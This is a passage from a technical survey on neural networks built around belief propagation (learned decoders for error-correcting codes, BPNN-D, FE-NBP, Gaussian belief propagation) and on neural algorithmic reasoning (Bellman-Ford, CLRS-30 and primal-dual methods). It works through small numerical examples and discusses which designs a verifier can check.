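The answer is exact because the lawn's graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops. Cutting any edge of a tree splits it into two pieces with no variable in common. Once the messages settle, the message across that edge equals the product of all the factors in the piece behind it, summed over that piece's variables. Because the pieces share no variables, multiplying their separate sums gives the same result as summing over every combination. For a chain of a hundred yes-or-no variables, this takes 99 tables of four entries each, instead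 of one table with about 10^30 rows.

### What goes wrong in a triangle

In a small example, three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, are joined in pairs by factors worth 2 if the two variables are equal and 1 if they are not. Evidence favours "yes" for A by 3 to 1. The scores of all eight combinations add up to 56. Those with A = yes contribute 42 and those with B = yes contribute 34, so the exact marginals are 0.750 for A and 0.607 for B. By symmetry, C has the same marginal as B.

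With only two values, a message can be reduced to the odds of "yes". A pair factor that receives odds r passes on odds of (2r + 1)/(r + 2). A's evidence of 3 reaches B as 1.4, goes on to C as about 1.12 and returns to A as about 1.04. The same happens in the other direction round the triangle. The equations stop a variable from sending a message straight back where it came from, but they don't stop the message from returning by another route.

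| Iteration | Belief that A = yes | Belief that B = yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.764 | 0.613 |
| Settled | 0.764 | 0.613 |
| Exact | 0.750 | 0.607 |

B and C have no evidence, so A's odds should stay at 3. They are exactly right for two iterations and go wrong at the third, when A's own evidence comes back to it from both sides. Belief propagation multiplies the odds by 1.04 twice, and they settle at 3.24.

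The error is small here because the evidence weakens each time it crosses a factor. Stronger factors let more of it return, and on some graphs with loops the messages never settle. Even so, the method often works well. *Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs* (Garcia Satorras and Welling, 2021) gives the example of low-density parity-check codes, which Wi-Fi and 5G use to correct transmission errors. The graphs of these codes have loops, but so few connections that most loops are long.

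Belief propagation also gives an estimate of Z, computed from the final beliefs with a formula called the Bethe approximation. The estimate is exact on a tree. For the triangle it is about 54.5, while the true value is 56.

### Weighted messages in decoders

Most of the early work on learned belief propagation concerned error-correcting codes. The sender adds extra bits so that certain groups of bits each contain an even number of ones, and the receiver uses these parity checks to infer the original bits from a noisy signal. In the factor graph, each bit is a variable and each check is a factor that scores 1 for an even group and 0 for an odd one. Suppose a check covers three bits, and the other two are 0 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The third is then 0 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Decoders do this calculation in log-odds, ℓ = log(P(0)/P(1)), which turns the products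 at each variable into sums:

bit to check: ℓ_bit + Σ (messages from the bit's other checks)

check to bit: 2 tanh⁻¹ ∏ tanh(m/2), over messages m from the check's other bits.

Belief propagation decodes many short codes poorly because their dense checks create many short loops in the graph. Nachmani, Be'ery and Burshtein (2016), in *Learning to Decode Linear Codes Using Deep Learning*, unrolled five iterations into ten hidden layers, each with one unit per edge of the graph. They put a trainable weight on every term of the sums at the bits and left the check equation unchanged. Training can then shrink the messages from checks that sit on many short loops.

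With all its weights set to one, the network is plain belief propagation. With any weights, it keeps a symmetry of the original, provided the noise treats 0 and 1 alike. If the sender transmits a different codeword and the noise stays the same, the log-odds of every changed bit reverse their sign. Reversing the messages in a weighted sum reverses the sum, and each check contains an even number of changed bits, so every message keeps its size and the decoder makes its mistakes in the same places. Noisy copies of a single codeword are therefore enough for training. Otherwise, a code that carries 45 bits of data would need examples from 2^45 codewords. The symmetry also lets a verifier rule out that the decoder is more reliable on some codewords than on others.

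Adding weights makes belief propagation inexact on trees, where every message is already correct and any weight other than one distorts the answer. The weights generally also change the fixed points, the sets of messages that the equations leave unchanged. On a code with 63 transmitted bits, the trained weights ranged from −0.8 to 2.2. A negative weight counts a check's message as evidence for the opposite value, which has no counterpart in the laws of probability. Still, the network had no more bit errors than plain belief propagation at any noise level tested, and five of its layer pairs did as well as 50 ordinary iterations. It needed up to 0.9 decibels less signal strength for the same error rate, or about a fifth less power.

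Nachmani and colleagues reasoned that a well-trained decoder cannot do worse than plain belief propagation, since training could always choose weights of one. That is true of the best weights on the training distribution, but it does not cover other inputs. In the triangle, suppose the training examples only ever have evidence on A. Giving a weight of 0 to both messages into A, and 0.89 to the messages B and C send each other, produces the exact marginals, 0.750 for A and 0.607 for B and C. The network therefore beats plain belief propagation on every training example. If the 3-to-1 evidence moves from A to B, the correct marginal for A is 0.607. Plain belief propagation gives 0.613, but the weighted network gives 0.5 because the messages into A have no effect.

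Sharing the weights between iterations leaves less room for this and reduces accuracy only slightly. Nachmani, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Methods for Improved Decoding of Linear Codes*, reused one set of weights at every iteration and gained up to 1.5 decibels over belief propagation. They kept the weights on the channel's own log-odds at one because training them did not improve results. On versions of the same codes whose checks form fewer short loops, the largest gain fell from 1.5 to 1.0 decibels for one code and from 1.3 to 0.6 for another. This fits the explanation that the weights compensate for loops, although a substantial gain remained.

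They also trained a decoder with a single parameter. It uses min-sum, an approximation that needs less computation because it replaces the tanh formula with the smallest incoming magnitude, and it takes a weighted average of each new message and the previous one. Training set the weight on the previous message to 0.863. Averaging doesn't change the fixed points, because a message that has stopped changing equals the average of its old and new values. The gain was similar to that of some decoders with a weight on every edge. The single-parameter decoder is also much easier to explain and defend than one with thousands of weights that can move the fixed points.

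*Adaptive Learned Belief Propagation for Decoding Error-Correcting Codes* (Tasdighi and Yousefi, 2025) reports that weighted decoders have shown gains in earlier work at block lengths up to about 1,000 bits, but remain impractical for most real applications. Optical links, for example, need codes of up to tens of thousands of bits and error rates near 10^−15, which would require an unmanageable number of training examples. The paper proposes decoders that choose new weights for each received word. In one version, several decoders with weights from a fixed list run in parallel, and the number of failed checks determines which result is used. In another, a small convolutional network sets the weights from the received log-odds. With a similar amount of computation, the adaptive decoders had bit error rates up to ten times lower than decoders with fixed weights.

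The version that chooses weights by which parity checks fail is easier to verify. Which checks fail depends only on the noise, so this version keeps the codeword symmetry, and a verifier can examine every set of weights on the list. A convolutional network that reads signed log-odds could choose different weights for different codewords, so the symmetry would need a separate argument.

Decoders from 2026 differ in how much they leave to training. *Variational Diffusion Channel Decoder* (2026) places belief propagation inside a decoder that removes noise in stages, and it learns one shared weight per layer, applied only to the messages from checks to bits. It argues that further weights would be largely redundant, because a bit's total and its outgoing message differ by only one incoming message. Decoders for quantum computers leave more to training. *Logical Neural Belief Propagation for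 Linear-Complexity Decoding of Surface Codes* (Kwak, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains weights for the messages, the prior log-odds and the damping, which averages new messages with earlier ones. *Neural Belief-Matching Decoding for Topological Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) uses a separate weight for each edge and iteration. Different physical errors can have the same effect on the stored information, so its training loss is lowest whenever the estimated error is equivalent to the true one. A decoder trained this way need not output the marginal of each individual error, so exact marginals would be the wrong target for testing it, as with the unrolled networks that used the Lasso's architecture but not its objective.

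### Learning how the messages move

Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, put the learned part somewhere safer. In ordinary damping, each updated message is the new value plus a fraction α of the difference between the old value and the new one. Their layer, BPNN-D, computes this adjustment with a learned function H, which takes the differences for all the factor-to-variable messages at once:

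updated = new + H(old − new).

Suppose the messages have stopped changing, so that updated equals old. Writing d for old − new, the equation becomes d = H(d). If zero is the only input that H leaves unchanged, then d must be zero, so the old message equals the new one and the messages are at a fixed point of belief propagation. The converse also holds, so as long as H meets this condition, the layer has exactly the fixed points of the original algorithm, however H is trained. A designer can guarantee the condition by setting H(d) = d + G(d) − G(0), where G is any invertible function and can be a large neural network.

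BPNN-D keeps both the strengths and the errors of belief propagation. On a tree, a BPNN-D layer that has converged gives the exact Z. In a graph of yes-or-no variables whose factors favour agreement, the Bethe approximation at a fixed point never exceeds Z. The triangle meets this condition, and its Bethe approximation of 54.5 is below its Z of 56. But the theorem does not bound the marginals, and belief propagation overestimates A's. The triangle has only one fixed point, so any BPNN-D layer that converges on the triangle must give 0.764 for A's marginal, however it is trained.

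The theorems identify the layer's fixed points but do not show that the layer reaches one. Kuck and colleagues state that BPNN-D converges on a tree within as many iterations as the tree's height, but the condition on H is not enough to guarantee this. The function H(d) = −5d meets the condition because it leaves only zero unchanged. With this function, the error in a message from a factor at the edge of the tree would grow fivefold at each iteration. A builder should therefore limit how much H can amplify a difference, or check convergence on every run.

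Kuck and colleagues trained a layer on 50 grids of 100 yes-or-no variables and tested it on 50 more. The layer converged on all 50 test grids, in a median of 1.7 times fewer iterations than plain belief propagation, which failed to converge on six within 200 iterations. On the other 44, the layer's typical error in log Z was 0.97, against 7.20 for belief propagation. A graph with loops can have several fixed points. Training could not add new ones, but it influenced which one the network reached, and on ten of the grids the learned layer reached one with a much tighter bound.

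For harder problems, a final layer called BPNN-B passes the beliefs from every iteration to two small networks, which estimate log Z directly. The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound or to be exact on trees, though a designer can initialise the layer to the Bethe approximation. On graphs representing small communities, a network with this layer and less constrained message layers had a validation error in log Z of 4.15, compared with 11.14 for belief propagation and 7.93 for an ordinary graph neural network, which repeatedly updates a vector at each node from its neighbours' vectors.

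Kuck and colleagues also tested the network with two features removed. Without averaging over the order in which a factor lists its variables, the error rose to 5.63. They then also dropped the rule against sending evidence straight back, a small part of the algorithm, so that each message could include what its recipient had just sent. The error rose to 8.43, worse than the ordinary graph network's.

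Another test was counting the solutions of logical formulas. This count is a partition function if satisfied constraints score 1 and violated ones score 0. On one family of problems, the network's typical error in the log count was 0.30, compared with 2.5 for an established approximate counter. The network was also 248 times faster when run in batches on a graphics processor, but the median speed-up on an ordinary processor was 2.2. A single network trained on all the problem families had a validation error of 5.31, which means its counts were off by a factor of about 200.

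### Rewriting the messages

Garcia Satorras and Welling give a graph neural network direct access to the messages. Their system alternates between the two procedures. Belief propagation runs one iteration, the graph network reads the resulting messages and runs for two iterations of its own, and each factor-to-variable message then becomes

s × (belief propagation's message) + u,

where s is a positive number and u a positive vector, both computed by learned networks. The factor s has no effect by itself, since belief propagation rescales its messages anyway. If u is always zero, the system is therefore plain belief propagation. The training loss includes the average size of u, which encourages the network to stay close to the original algorithm but sets no limit on how far any message can move.

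A nonzero u generally preserves neither the fixed points nor the exactness on trees, but it means the network can correct for a wrong factor graph. Garcia Satorras and Welling tested this on grids of 16 yes-or-no variables by adding weak interactions between all pairs and leaving them out of the factor graph. The numbers below are divergences between the estimated and true marginals, where zero is a perfect match.

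| Method | Correct graph | Medium omissions | Large omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 0.0190 | 0.2081 | 0.3121 |
| Damped belief propagation | 0.0055 | 0.1318 | 0.1961 |
| Graph network alone | 0.0141 | 0.1170 | 0.1659 |
| Combined system | 0.0091 | 0.1057 | 0.1697 |

With the correct graph, simple damping beat every learned method. The combined system did best with medium omissions, but with large omissions the graph network alone did slightly better. On a 96-bit code, the combined system nearly matched the standard decoder under Gaussian noise, which that decoder was designed for. It made fewer errors than the standard decoder when 5% of the bits also received bursts of interference, which that decoder does not model.

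These results are useful because a model of the world is usually only roughly right. They also mean that the output depends on the weights of a graph network as well as on the evidence and the stated model. In the verifier's test for the Scientist AI, a correction for missing interactions and a bias towards some outcome would both enter through u, and nothing in the structure separates them. The graph network's vectors start from random values, so the same evidence can give slightly different answers on different runs unless the builder fixes the random draw.

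### Keeping the symmetries

Writing down a factor graph requires arbitrary choices about how to number the variables, how to order them inside each factor and whether "yes" or "no" comes first. These choices don't change the distribution or the answer belief propagation gives, but they may change the output of a learned component.

Sun, Kuck and colleagues (2021) showed in *Equivariant Neural Network for Factor Graphs* that the answers of earlier belief propagation neural networks can depend on the order in which a variable's values are listed, because these networks feed whole message vectors into ordinary neural networks that treat each position differently. In the triangle, if the evidence favours "no" for A by 3 to 1 instead of "yes", the correct answers are the same numbers with the labels swapped. The earlier networks could report 0.76 in one case and 0.71 in the other, which would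 favour one value with no basis in the evidence, as the doubled penalty did in the rain forecast.

Their alternative, FE-NBP, keeps belief propagation's equations and learns only the damping ratio α. One small network computes α for each entry of each factor-to-variable message, using the old and new values and the current beliefs. Because the same network handles every entry, all three symmetries hold for any weights. FE-NBP also preserves the fixed points, although Sun and colleagues do not present this as the main point. When a message has stopped changing, the damped update reduces to (1 − α)(old − new) = 0. A sigmoid keeps α below one, so the old and new values must be equal. Since α is also positive, each update lies between the old and new values, and the runaway case of H(d) = −5d cannot occur.

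They also built a less constrained model, FE-GNN, which replaces most of the update with learned functions but still combines the messages with each factor's table as belief propagation does. It keeps the symmetries of numbering and of order within factors, but not the symmetry between a variable's values. With 50 or 100 training graphs, FE-NBP had the lowest error of all the methods. With more than 1,000, it stopped improving and FE-GNN had lower error.

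When the factors were asymmetric, meaning that swapping two variables changed the table, graph networks that ignored the order of variables within factors had a divergence of about 0.38. Plain belief propagation had 0.029 and FE-GNN had 0.011. Ignoring the order made the networks' divergence more than ten times that of belief propagation, the algorithm they were meant to improve on.

| Network | What training sets | Keeps the fixed points | Exact on trees | Treats a variable's values alike |
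|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted messages (Nachmani and colleagues) | Weights on the messages | No | No | Yes |
| BPNN-D (Kuck and colleagues) | A joint adjustment to all message changes | Yes, with the condition on H | Yes, once converged | No |
| Graph network rewriting messages (Garcia Satorras and Welling) | A graph neural network | No | No | No |
| FE-NBP (Sun and colleagues) | A damping ratio for each message entry | Yes | Yes, once converged | Yes |
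| FE-GNN (Sun and colleagues) | Most of the message update | No | No | No |

The theorems apply only once the messages have converged, and a network with a fixed number of layers, such as ten, may stop well before that. Stopping early can help, as it would for A in the triangle after two iterations. If a trained FE-NBP network outputs something other than 0.764 there, it is because it stopped early. Someone who wants to rely on the theorems can keep running the layers at test time and check that the messages settle, but this may lose some of the accuracy gained in training.

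### Learning the factors

All of these networks take the factor graph as given and change how messages are passed. One can instead keep the algorithm unchanged and learn the factors, which are the part of the model that describes the world.

In the triangle, this would mean estimating from data how strongly the variables agree. A person can read the result but can easily misread it. With no evidence, the combinations in which A and B agree have 20 of the total weight of 28, so the odds of agreement are 2.5 to 1, while the factor between A and B is 2. The rest of the agreement comes through C. The learned value also depends on the inference algorithm used in training. If a designer adjusts the factor until belief propagation's answer for B matches the true 0.607, the factor comes out at about 1.94. This compensates for part of the error from the loop, but the answer for A is still wrong, at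 0.762. A table trained this way is tuned to make this particular algorithm work well, and it describes the variables only approximately. With a better inference algorithm, it would give worse answers than the true value of 2.

*Learning in Deep Factor Graphs with Gaussian Belief Propagation* (Nabarro, van der Wilk and Davison, 2024) extends the idea to whole neural networks. Its graph treats the weights as variables, along with the inputs, outputs and activations. Factors between layers penalise the squared difference between an activation and the value that the neighbouring layer predicts for it. Training is inference about the weights given the data, and prediction is inference about the output given the weights and an input, so both use the same message equations. Each message is a Gaussian distribution, which takes two numbers to describe for a single variable. The posterior over the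 weights after one batch of data becomes the prior for the next, so the network can discard each example after using it.

When all the factors are linear and Gaussian, belief propagation is guaranteed to give the correct means if it converges, even on a graph with loops. A neural network needs non-linear factors, though. The method approximates each of these with a linear function around the current estimate and updates the approximation as the messages change, so the guarantee no longer holds.

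Nabarro and colleagues first tested the approach on removing noise from a video. Graphs with learned filters did better than a hand-written rule that neighbouring pixels should be similar, and a five-layer graph did better than a single layer. In image classification, one pass through the MNIST set of handwritten digits gave 98.16% accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was 53.1%. *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation* (Lucibello, Pittorino and colleagues, 2021), the previous point of comparison, reported 97.40% and 41.3%. Training on MNIST took about three hours on a graphics card, while a conventional network trained by back-propagation takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

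Lucibello and colleagues had already found that the graph of a neural network's weights is extremely loopy and that plain belief propagation has trouble converging on it. Hidden units in the same layer are interchangeable, which pulls the messages towards a solution where all the units do the same thing. The researchers started from slightly uneven priors to break this symmetry, added damping, and ran only one or a few iterations per batch, without waiting for convergence. They describe the convergence and the quality of the approximation in deep networks as unpredictable.

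The algorithm in these networks is as easy to follow as it is in the wet-grass example, and a verifier could check that any single message obeys the equations. But the factors now depend on large sets of learned filters instead of four probabilities, so someone looking for a hidden bias towards one outcome would have to search those filters.

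## Training a network to carry out a textbook algorithm

The unrolled networks and most of the belief propagation networks start with an algorithm's equations built in, and training adjusts constants or adds corrections. Neural algorithmic reasoning builds in much less. The designer arranges general-purpose learned modules to roughly match the structure of a classical algorithm, and the network learns the individual steps from examples of the algorithm running.

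Veličković and Blundell (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, gave the field its name and its standard design. They point out that a correct sorting algorithm works on lists of any length, a guarantee that no trained network has. But algorithms need their inputs in a fixed, simplified form. For example, in a 1955 study of railway bottlenecks, Harris and Ross had to reduce the capacity of each stretch of track to a single number, and admitted that choosing the numbers was largely a matter of judgement. If the numbers are poor, the algorithm solves the wrong problem, even though it makes no errors. A network that carries out the algorithm on long vectors instead of single numbers could keep more of what people know about each stretch of track.

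### Encoder, processor and decoder

The standard design has three parts. An encoder turns the current input into a vector for each node of a graph. A processor, usually a graph neural network, updates these vectors once for each step of the algorithm. A decoder then translates them back into the quantities that the algorithm keeps, such as distances. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, wrote one step as

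z = encode(x, h), h′ = process(z, edges), y = decode(z, h′),

where x is the algorithm's current state, h is the set of vectors left over from the previous step, and y is the predicted new state, parts of which become the next x. A small additional network decides when to stop.

Veličković and Blundell propose using this design in two stages. They would first train all three parts on synthetic inputs, using the real algorithm to compute the right answers. They would then freeze the processor and train a new encoder and decoder for raw data, such as live traffic readings.

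The 2019 network had a linear encoder and decoder so that most of the computation had to happen in the processor. Some newer designs have more elaborate encoders. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026), for example, uses a graph network in the encoder and trains it to retain the algorithm's current state. The design is partly legible because a person can read the decoded state at every step. But the 2019 network had a vector of 32 numbers for each node, while a shortest-path algorithm keeps only one distance and one pointer. The vectors could therefore hold information that the decoder doesn't output.

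### One algorithm step as one layer

The field's usual example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from a source node. Every node holds the best distance found so far, which starts at 0 for the source and at infinity for the rest. At each step, every node v looks at its neighbours u and updates its distance:

x_v ← min(x_v, min over u of (x_u + w_uv)),

where w_uv is the length of the edge between them. Suppose that the source S has roads of length 4 to A and 1 to B, that A and B are 2 apart, and that C is 1 from A and 5 from B.

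| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 4, from S | 1, from S | ∞ |
| 2 | 3, from B | 1, from S | 5, from A |
| 3 | 3, from B | 1, from S | 4, from A |

All the nodes update at once, so C still uses A's old distance of 4 at step 2. A fourth step changes nothing, and the pointers give the shortest route to C as S, B, A, C.

A layer of a graph neural network has the form

h_v′ = update(h_v, combine over u of message(h_v, h_u, w_uv)).

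A layer performs one step of Bellman-Ford if the message is x_u + w_uv, the combining operation is the minimum, and the update takes the smaller of the old distance and the new one. Many networks combine messages with a maximum instead, which works equally well because min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). At step 2, for example, A receives distances of 4 from S and 3 from B, and −max(−4, −3) = 3. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) uses this identity to show that a network can simulate Bellman-Ford with the maximum as its only nonlinear operation.

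The architecture already supplies the loops over nodes and neighbours. All that the message function has to learn is to add two numbers.

### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, turned this observation into a definition. It uses the sample complexity of a function f, written C(f, ε, δ). This is the smallest number of training examples after which the learned function is within ε of f on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs from the training distribution. A network with n modules algorithmically aligns with a target function g, at level M, if there are functions f₁, …, fₙ that make the network compute g when they replace its modules, and if

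n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M.

For example, if a network's message module takes 300 examples to learn and its update module takes 1,000, then M is 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. An ordinary network that receives the whole graph as one long list counts as a single module, and it would need enough examples to learn the loops as well.

Xu and colleagues prove that a network aligned at level M can learn g from M examples, with ε and δ larger by constant factors. When the target is the sum of squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, their bound on the number of examples is larger for an ordinary network than for a graph network by a factor that grows as ℓ². Alignment also predicts some failures. Deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Graph networks failed at this task, but a network designed around exhaustive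 search generalised.

All of this concerns how much data a network needs, not what it can express, since an ordinary network can represent every function that a graph network can. It also doesn't establish what a trained network contains. The definition requires only that suitable module functions exist, and training may find a shortcut that gives the same answers on the training graphs. In the theorem, the modules end up close to the algorithm's steps only because the proof assumes that the designer trains them one at a time on the correct output of each step. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are not available in practice, although they saw the same pattern when they trained whole networks at once.

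Later work often uses the term more loosely. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) takes alignment to mean solving problems by reasoning consistently with the algorithm, and it treats a high benchmark score as evidence of this. The formal sense does not describe how the trained network reasons, so readers need to know which sense is meant when a network is called "algorithmically aligned."

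### Choosing how nodes combine messages

In their 2019 experiments, Veličković and colleagues trained networks on 20-node graphs to carry out Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together, then tested them on larger graphs. They compared several ways of combining messages. The table shows how often the final pointer to the previous node on the shortest route was correct.

| Messages combined by | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
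|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| Mean | 93.2% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Sum | 80.5% | 52.1% | 37.3% |
| Attention (best version) | 60.4% | 49.7% | 44.9% |

The mean does almost as well as the maximum at the training size but much worse at 100 nodes. When A receives distances of 4 and 3, their mean is 3.5 and their sum is 7. A network can learn to compensate for this if nodes have roughly as many neighbours as in training, but the compensation fails when that number changes.

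Attention takes a weighted average with learned weights. If the weights fall off as exp(−distance/T), where T is the temperature, A gets 3.27 at T = 1 and 3.01 at T = 0.2. The result can come close to the minimum but never equal it. An advantage of attention is that the same mechanism can learn to select in one task and to average in another.

Sums are the right choice when the algorithm adds things up, so a designer should match the network to the algorithm one operation at a time.

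### Choosing the processor

The processor can send messages between all pairs of nodes or only along edges that matter to the algorithm. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on thirty algorithms. At the training size of 16 nodes, a fully connected message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly all of them. At 64 nodes it averaged 45.0%, while a pointer graph network, which uses only the edges that the inputs and the algorithm's intermediate states mark as relevant, averaged 50.8%. Veličković and colleagues suggest that the fully connected network's extra freedom makes it easier to overfit to details such as the size of the training graphs.

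Another option is to keep a vector for each pair of nodes. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) does this, following the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the distance between every pair of nodes by checking whether a route through a third node is shorter. The network updates the vector for a pair (i, k) by attending over every middle node j, using the vectors for (i, j) and (j, k). It learns how to join two routes and how to weigh the alternatives, and it considers all the middle nodes at once, whereas Floyd-Warshall goes through them in order.

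Working with pairs of nodes lets results spread faster. In the four-node example, one round of joining finds the distance of 3 from S to A, and a second joins that to the road from A to C and gets 4. Bellman-Ford needed three steps, and the difference grows on longer routes because each round can double the number of edges covered. But working with pairs takes more computation. A 64-node graph has 4,096 ordered pairs and 262,144 combinations of a pair with a middle node, and every layer goes through all of them.

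The designer also decides whether the processor carries its hidden vectors from one step to the next. In many textbook algorithms, the current state determines the next one, so nothing else needs to be carried. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bohde and colleagues, who found that performance improved when the network discarded these vectors and rebuilt its state from the input and its own prediction of the algorithm's current state. Dropping the vectors also makes the network more legible, because the 32 numbers per node can no longer pass unreported information between steps.

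### Hints, outputs or rewards

A hint is a training target that records an algorithm's intermediate state, such as a row of the Bellman-Ford table. During training, the 2022 networks received the true hints half the time and their own predictions otherwise, so that they learned to continue from slightly wrong states.

The main argument for hints is that answers alone do not identify an algorithm. Insertion sort and quicksort give the same output for every list and differ only in their intermediate states. Hints also improved accuracy in the 2019 experiments. When Veličković and colleagues trained the network only on the final pointers and on when to stop, its accuracy on Bellman-Ford at 100 nodes fell from 88.8% to 78.8%. On Prim's algorithm, which adds one node at a time to build the tree with the smallest total edge weight connecting all the nodes, it fell from 90.0% to 23.6%. Bellman-Ford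 and breadth-first search both look through a node's neighbours, and learning them together helped as well. Without breadth-first search, accuracy on Bellman-Ford at 100 nodes fell to 81.1%.

Training on outputs alone needs no such records and leaves the network free to find a computation that suits its architecture. Yu and colleagues found that removing hints improved FloydNet on most tasks, and that the version without hints did better on inputs of up to 256 items. When they examined its layers on the task of finding the subarray with the largest sum, the intermediate predictions resembled those of the textbook method, but they caution that this does not establish that the network executes that method. Training without hints also makes the network less legible, since it no longer ties any internal quantity to a step that people know. Even with hints, though, networks usually deviate from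 the target algorithm in subtle ways, as Veličković and colleagues noted in 2022.

The 2025 work by Schutz and colleagues adds a third option by treating the algorithm as a series of decisions. The state contains the input and the algorithm's current values, and the network chooses a node or an edge. Ordinary code then carries out the algorithm's basic update. For Bellman-Ford, the network picks an edge, and the code checks whether that edge gives a shorter route. On the four-node graph, picking S–B, B–A and A–C in that order completes the task. The code does the addition, so the network cannot get it wrong. The code also masks out any choices that the problem forbids.

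This kind of network can learn by imitating a known algorithm's choices or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each choice is the change it makes to a score J of the current state, so the rewards add up to the total improvement in J. Imitation worked better on the textbook problems. On 64-node graphs, the imitating network reached a fully correct Bellman-Ford solution 93.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for a standard network trained on hints. This comparison somewhat favors the imitating network, because its run ended as soon as the solution was correct, which requires an outside check. For reinforcement learning on breadth-first search, results depended heavily on the choice of J. When the only reward was for a correct final answer, one training run reached 100% and the others reached 0%. For Bellman-Ford, no network trained by reinforcement learning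 got more than 40% of validation graphs right.

Training with rewards makes more sense when nobody has a good algorithm to imitate. But it also brings back the feedback about results that the Scientist AI's designers exclude, which makes it harder to argue that the network has no goals.

### CLRS-30 and SALSA-CLRS

CLRS-30, a benchmark from 2022, is named for the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković and colleagues started with 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept 30 algorithms, covering sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. They left out NP-hard problems, because they could not reliably generate correct answers for large cases, and tasks with numerical outputs, because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. In shortest-path problems, the network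 therefore outputs predecessor pointers, and the distances appear only as hints.

The standard training set for each algorithm has 1,000 runs on inputs of 16 nodes. The test set has 32 runs on inputs of 64 nodes, or 2,048 runs when each input has only one answer. The score is the micro-F1, which for pointers is the share of nodes whose pointer is correct. In the 2022 experiments, the networks ran for as many steps as the true hint sequence had, so they got some help even at test time.

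| System | Year | CLRS-30 average |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer graph network | 2022 | 50.8% |
| Triplet-GMPNN | 2022 | 76.0% |
| Spark | 2026 | 83.9% |
| GraphIR | 2026 | 89.2% |
| FloydNet | 2026 | 96.6% |
| Mohsenvand's attention layer | 2026 | 97.2% |

The three middle scores, for Triplet-GMPNN, Spark and GraphIR, come from *GraphIR* (2026). Spark and GraphIR use a language model to propose network architectures and keep those that do well on depth-first search. Each has fewer than half a million parameters. The two highest scores come from networks that keep a vector for every pair of nodes. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained one network on all thirty tasks without hints, whereas ten of FloydNet's thirty scores come from runs with hints. With a separate network for each task, Mohsenvand's layer averaged 97.0% without hints, 2.2 points above FloydNet's runs without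 hints, though this result comes from a single-author preprint.

An average over nodes can hide serious failures, because one wrong pointer may ruin every route that passes through it. If each pointer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 64 pointers will be right on only about 53% of graphs, and at 95% accuracy, on fewer than 4%. SALSA-CLRS, a 2023 benchmark by Minder and colleagues, reports the share of graphs on which every label is correct, and it tests networks on larger graphs and a wider range of sizes than CLRS-30.

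Progress looks less complete by this stricter standard. Schutz and colleagues found that the standard hint-trained network got every pointer right on 2.6% of 64-node graphs for Prim's algorithm. They estimated 4.3% for a later network that discards its hidden vectors, and their own imitation-trained network reached 59.0%. One network restricted to discrete internal states reached 100% on that task. An average of 97% across tasks could come from a few weak tasks or from scattered errors in all of them. A stricter version of the layer was right on every test input for nine of the twelve tasks whose answers depend only on comparisons between numbers, so Mohsenvand's errors come at least partly from a few weak tasks.

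### Hard optimisation problems

CLRS-30 contains only problems with fast exact algorithms. In *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, He and Vitercik (2025) extended the method to NP-hard problems by training networks on approximation algorithms, which run quickly and guarantee an answer within some factor of the best one.

One of the problems is vertex cover, the task of finding the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that touches every edge. In the four-node graph, suppose S and C each have weight 2 and A and B each have weight 3. The primal-dual algorithm gives every edge a value that starts at zero. It divides each node's remaining weight by its number of uncovered edges, then raises each edge's value by the smaller of the results at its two ends. Here S and C have two edges each and A and B have three, so every result is 1 and all five values rise to 1. The algorithm then subtracts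 each edge's increase from the remaining weight of both its nodes, and any node whose weight reaches zero joins the cover.

All four nodes reach zero at once, so the algorithm returns a cover costing 10, while the cheapest cover, A and B, costs 6. The prices add up to 5, and no cover can cost less than that, because every edge needs a chosen node and the prices around a node never exceed its cost. Each price counts towards at most two nodes, so the algorithm's cover costs at most twice the total of the prices, and therefore at most twice as much as the cheapest cover.

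He and Vitercik's network has one set of vectors for nodes and another for edges. Edges combine messages by taking their minimum and nodes by taking their sum, as in the algorithm. They prove that an eight-layer version, with some setting of the weights, reproduces the algorithm exactly and so has the same approximation guarantee. As with alignment, the proof does not show that training finds those weights.

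The network was trained on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes, using hints from the algorithm and optimal covers, which an exact solver can find at that size. On graphs of 1,024 nodes, the network's covers cost 0.957 times as much as the algorithm's. Without the optimal covers in training, the ratio was 0.994, and without the hints it was 1.095. Replacing the minimum and the sum with means raised it to 1.126, which supports matching each operation to the algorithm's. On hitting set, a related problem, the full network did slightly worse than the algorithm at 1,024 nodes, with a ratio of 1.027.

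A network that consistently beats its algorithm by about 4% cannot be carrying out that algorithm exactly. The better covers are useful, but the algorithm's approximation guarantee no longer carries over to the network and would need a separate proof. The version trained without the best covers is easier to explain but gives worse answers.

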